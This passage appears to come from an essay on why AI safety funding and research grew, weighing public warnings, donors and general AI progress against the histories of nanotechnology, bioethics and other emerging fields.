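The years between the two waves are more informative, because AI kept improving while famous people said relatively little. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 without a major open letter following. Over the next two years people founded 23 technical groups, almost four times as many as in the previous four years. Progress and money were apparently enough to get these groups started without a new public warning, although earlier warnings may have helped to create the donors.

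ChatGPT explains the growth in papers and applicants from 2023 fairly well, but it explains the changes in funding poorly. Open Philanthropy's technical grants fell in 2023, when both ChatGPT and the letters should have raised them. The large increase came two years later, when the head of that work cited faster progress and AI agents that write code.

### Donors who already cared

Jaan Tallinn had been giving for seven years before Hawking and his co-authors published their article, and the warnings aren't needed to explain his donations. He and other early donors also help explain why the field had any organisations for new donors to support.

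Personal contact seems to have mattered more than the size of the audience. The Future of Life Institute counted 8,600 signatures on the research letter by the end of 2015 and 21,000 on a letter about autonomous weapons. The $10 million followed the research letter, which had fewer signatures, and came from a man who had attended a conference with 79 participants.

Coefficient Giving supplies most of the money, so how much this explanation accounts for depends almost entirely on that one funder. The dates suggest that the first wave led Karnofsky to act sooner but wasn't what convinced him. If so, each explanation partly accounts for the same funding.

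### Richer donors

Wealth explains cryptocurrency gifts much better than it explains Open Philanthropy's grants. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave FLI a large number of shiba inu cryptocurrency tokens. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (2026), he expected FLI to sell them for $10 million to $25 million, but FLI raised roughly $500 million. His views about AI can't explain why the gift was worth at least 20 times what he expected.

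Open Philanthropy reported that its available assets had fallen by half and then recovered half of the loss, though its total giving kept growing. It also expected the loss to reduce its giving to global health more than to catastrophic risks, because the best grants in global health differed less in value. A shortage of money therefore does not convincingly explain the drop in its technical AI safety grants.

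### More AI research of every kind

AI conferences grew so much that almost any topic gained papers, so a fair test compares safety with another topic at the same conferences. AI ethics is the obvious choice. In Silva and Oduro's count, safety's share of accepted papers rose by 5.9 percentage points between 2020 and 2025, while the share of ethics papers rose by 1.4. General growth can't explain the 4.5-point difference, which amounts to about 900 papers in 2025 alone.

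By 2025, ethics was down to 4.2 per cent of papers at the machine-learning and language conferences, where 97 per cent of the safety papers appeared. A move to specialist ethics conferences doesn't explain the drop, because the share of ethics researchers' work published there also fell, from 40 per cent in 2020–22 to 32 per cent in 2023–25.

This comparison works only if nothing else affected safety and ethics differently, but ChatGPT probably did. Silva and Oduro counted most work on attacking chatbots as safety and most work on social bias in chatbots as ethics. Attacks were a newer problem with more left to discover. The 900 papers therefore reflect the effects of both the warnings and chatbots.

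A comparison group can also mislead if people move between the groups. If an ethics researcher writes a safety paper instead of an ethics paper, the gap between the two counts grows by two papers, though only one person has changed subject. This may not have happened often. Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics researchers mostly stay within their own field, with 83.1 per cent of links falling within one field. But communities this separate may also have followed different trends before 2023.

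### Earlier money behind later warnings

Funding can also lead to warnings. The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on 30 May 2023, but Open Philanthropy began supporting the center well before then. Open Philanthropy recommended $5.16 million in November 2022. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) records another $1.43 million in February 2023, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) records about $4 million in April. These grants total about $10.6 million in the six months before the statement.

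The February grant mainly paid for philosophers to study AI safety, so it had little to do with public warnings. The other two were for general support, which the center could spend as it liked. Open Philanthropy described the center's work as research and field-building in November, and added advocacy to that description in April.

Open Philanthropy later listed the statement among the year's developments that its money had helped bring about. It had an interest in saying so, and Dan Hendrycks might have managed with a much smaller budget, since collecting signatures for one sentence costs little. Still, anyone who compared grants and warnings without checking which came first would credit the statement with attracting money that had helped to produce it.

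The same funder, the center's largest known donor, then left despite the publicity. In October, five months after the statement made headlines around the world, Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended an "exit grant" of $1.87 million, enough for about a year. Its short description of the grant gave no reason for leaving.

FLI's history is similar. It received Buterin's gift two years before the pause letter and, according to MEXC, turned towards political advocacy after selling the tokens. Long before the gift, Open Philanthropy had given FLI $100,000 for general support, despite some reservations about its plans. But FLI had organised the 2015 letter without a fortune, so it probably could have published another one without Buterin's money. The gift more likely paid for the years of campaigning that followed.

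If the first wave of warnings helped to persuade Open Philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy then helped to pay for the organisation behind the extinction statement, the second wave is partly a result of the first. In that case, the two waves aren't independent tests of whether warnings work, and the already small number of events to learn from is even smaller. The first wave may also deserve some credit for whatever the second achieved.

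### Bill Joy's warning in 2000

The warnings of 2014 followed an earlier one from a famous technologist. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in Wired magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre) threatened to make humans an endangered species. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traced his alarm to a 1998 meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He most feared machines and organisms that could copy themselves, and he wanted scientists to give up the most dangerous lines of research.

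Press coverage of nanotechnology grew quickly after Joy's article. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), in *Too Little, Too Late?*, found 183 mentions in the popular press in 1999, 423 in 2000 and more than 1,750 by 2003. They thought the article was perhaps as important as any other cause. But the US government launched its $270 million National Nanotechnology Initiative the same year the article appeared, so the cause of the publicity is as uncertain as in the 2023 AI case.

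Very little money went to studying the dangers. Over four years, the National Science Foundation spent about $10 million on research into nanotechnology's effects on society, out of roughly $2.7 billion in federal nanotechnology spending. That is less than 0.4 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for similar work in the Human Genome Project. The government had taken the idea of funding such research from earlier programmes, not from Joy. Leading nanotechnologists argued that self-copying machines were impossible, and after the initial attention the subject mostly disappeared from mainstream discussion.

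Joy's article may have had a delayed effect on Congress. A later nanotechnology law directed research centres to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible creation of AI that exceeds human abilities. Bennett and Sarewitz saw this provision as a response to the debate that began around the time of the article. The National Science Foundation then held a competition for a research centre worth about $2.6 million a year for five years. Local politics also helped, since Senate staff hoped the University of South Carolina would win.

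Joy's warning covered robotics as well as nanotechnology, yet 14 years later the AI safety field spent only $1.75 million a year. So a famous insider, a frightening argument and wide press coverage were not enough to create a field. The January 2015 signatories, unlike Joy, asked for more research instead of less. Leading AI researchers agreed with them, and a donor was ready with $10 million. We can't tell from one failure and one apparent success which of these differences mattered, but the researchers' agreement is a good candidate, because Joy's proposal had turned the relevant scientists against him.

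### Who benefited from nanotechnology's publicity

K. Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made nanotechnology famous, wanted to build tiny machines that would assemble products atom by atom. Members of Congress seem to have had his vision in mind when they voted billions for research, according to the magazine *The New Atlantis*. But the money went mostly to chemistry and materials science, and the government largely excluded Drexler from its initiative. Drexler (2004) complained in *Nanotechnology* that a much broader definition of nanotechnology had let specialists attach his exciting idea to unrelated work.

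The number of papers with "nano" in the title rose from 378 in 1990 to 1,677 in 1991 and 23,015 in 2003. Bennett and Sarewitz were almost certain that relabelling explained some of the increase, but new tools for seeing and moving atoms had also made new research possible.

The physicist Richard Jones agreed that the money gave existing fields a clear reason to call themselves nanotechnology. But in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011), he thought it too simple to say that ordinary scientists had taken the visionaries' money. Many branches of nanotechnology were well developed before the word became fashionable, and some already had useful products. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) examined Drexler's public dispute with the chemist Richard Smalley and argued that decisions about whose work counts as nanotechnology significantly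 affected funding and legislation.

Something similar may be happening in AI safety, where research on attacking and defending chatbots has far outgrown the abstract theory that MIRI favoured. But the AI safety pioneers did much better than Drexler, and people from the early network still direct much of the field's money.

### How other young fields grew

Open Philanthropy had Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI, study several such fields to learn how they usually start. He chose cases partly for their resemblance to AI safety in 2016. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, he concluded that the obvious methods, such as paying for conferences, fellowships and professorships, often work. Fields varied greatly in how much of their growth came from such efforts and how much from outside events.

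Muehlhauser's two examples of slow growth were Drexler's nanotechnology and cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. In both cases the founders sought popular attention before doing much technical work and were dismissive of scientists in neighbouring fields, who then worked to keep them out. Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether this had slowed either field, since both may have failed simply because their central claims were doubtful. If he was right about the danger, the mild wording of the January 2015 letter was probably a strength.

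The history of bioethics shows how comparing countries can help test a causal explanation. Muehlhauser cites the historian Robert Baker, who pointed out that new medical technology was just as disruptive in Europe as in the United States, yet bioethicists gained much less influence in Europe. The hard moral questions raised by heart transplants and research scandals in the 1960s and 1970s may therefore not fully explain the field's rise. Baker's explanation is that European medical societies kept control of medical ethics, while the American Medical Association had left it to each doctor's conscience, which gave philosophers and theologians room to become the experts.

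Philanthropists and other funders spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on American bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Muehlhauser had the impression that the field would have grown much more slowly without the philanthropists. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84 per cent required one by 1984. The shocking events mattered, but it also mattered that institutes and trained people were ready when courts and government commissions needed advice.

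The law-and-economics movement grew without any public alarm. The legal scholar Henry Manne raised money to teach economics to law professors and judges, and by 1990 about 40 per cent of American federal judges had attended one of his seminars. The Olin Foundation and other conservative donors spent at least $4.45 million on the subject from 1985 to 1989. This approach is closer to effective altruism's student groups and training courses than to an open letter.

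Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment compared fields more systematically for Rethink Priorities. They took ten fields that aimed to develop a technology, from fusion power to lab-grown meat, and recorded year by year whether each of 29 factors was present. Eight became self-sustaining, meaning they could attract money and talent without relying on a small group of people or funders. This took a median of 18 years.

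Several of the eight had no prestigious advocate and were not widely known when they reached that point, so fame does not seem to be necessary. All eight had early prototypes and no serious opposition from mainstream scientists. The two that failed, one of them Drexler's, faced such opposition and had no early prototypes. Both had received at least a decade of funding from sources willing to accept failure, which was apparently not enough.

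Snodin and Kinniment warned that their data can't establish causes, and that they had probably picked unusually ambitious failures. The fields they studied also set out to build a technology, whereas AI safety researchers mostly try to make someone else's technology less dangerous. Publicity did sometimes help. In their brief history of fusion power, a false news report in 1951 convinced governments that they were falling behind and helped start the field.
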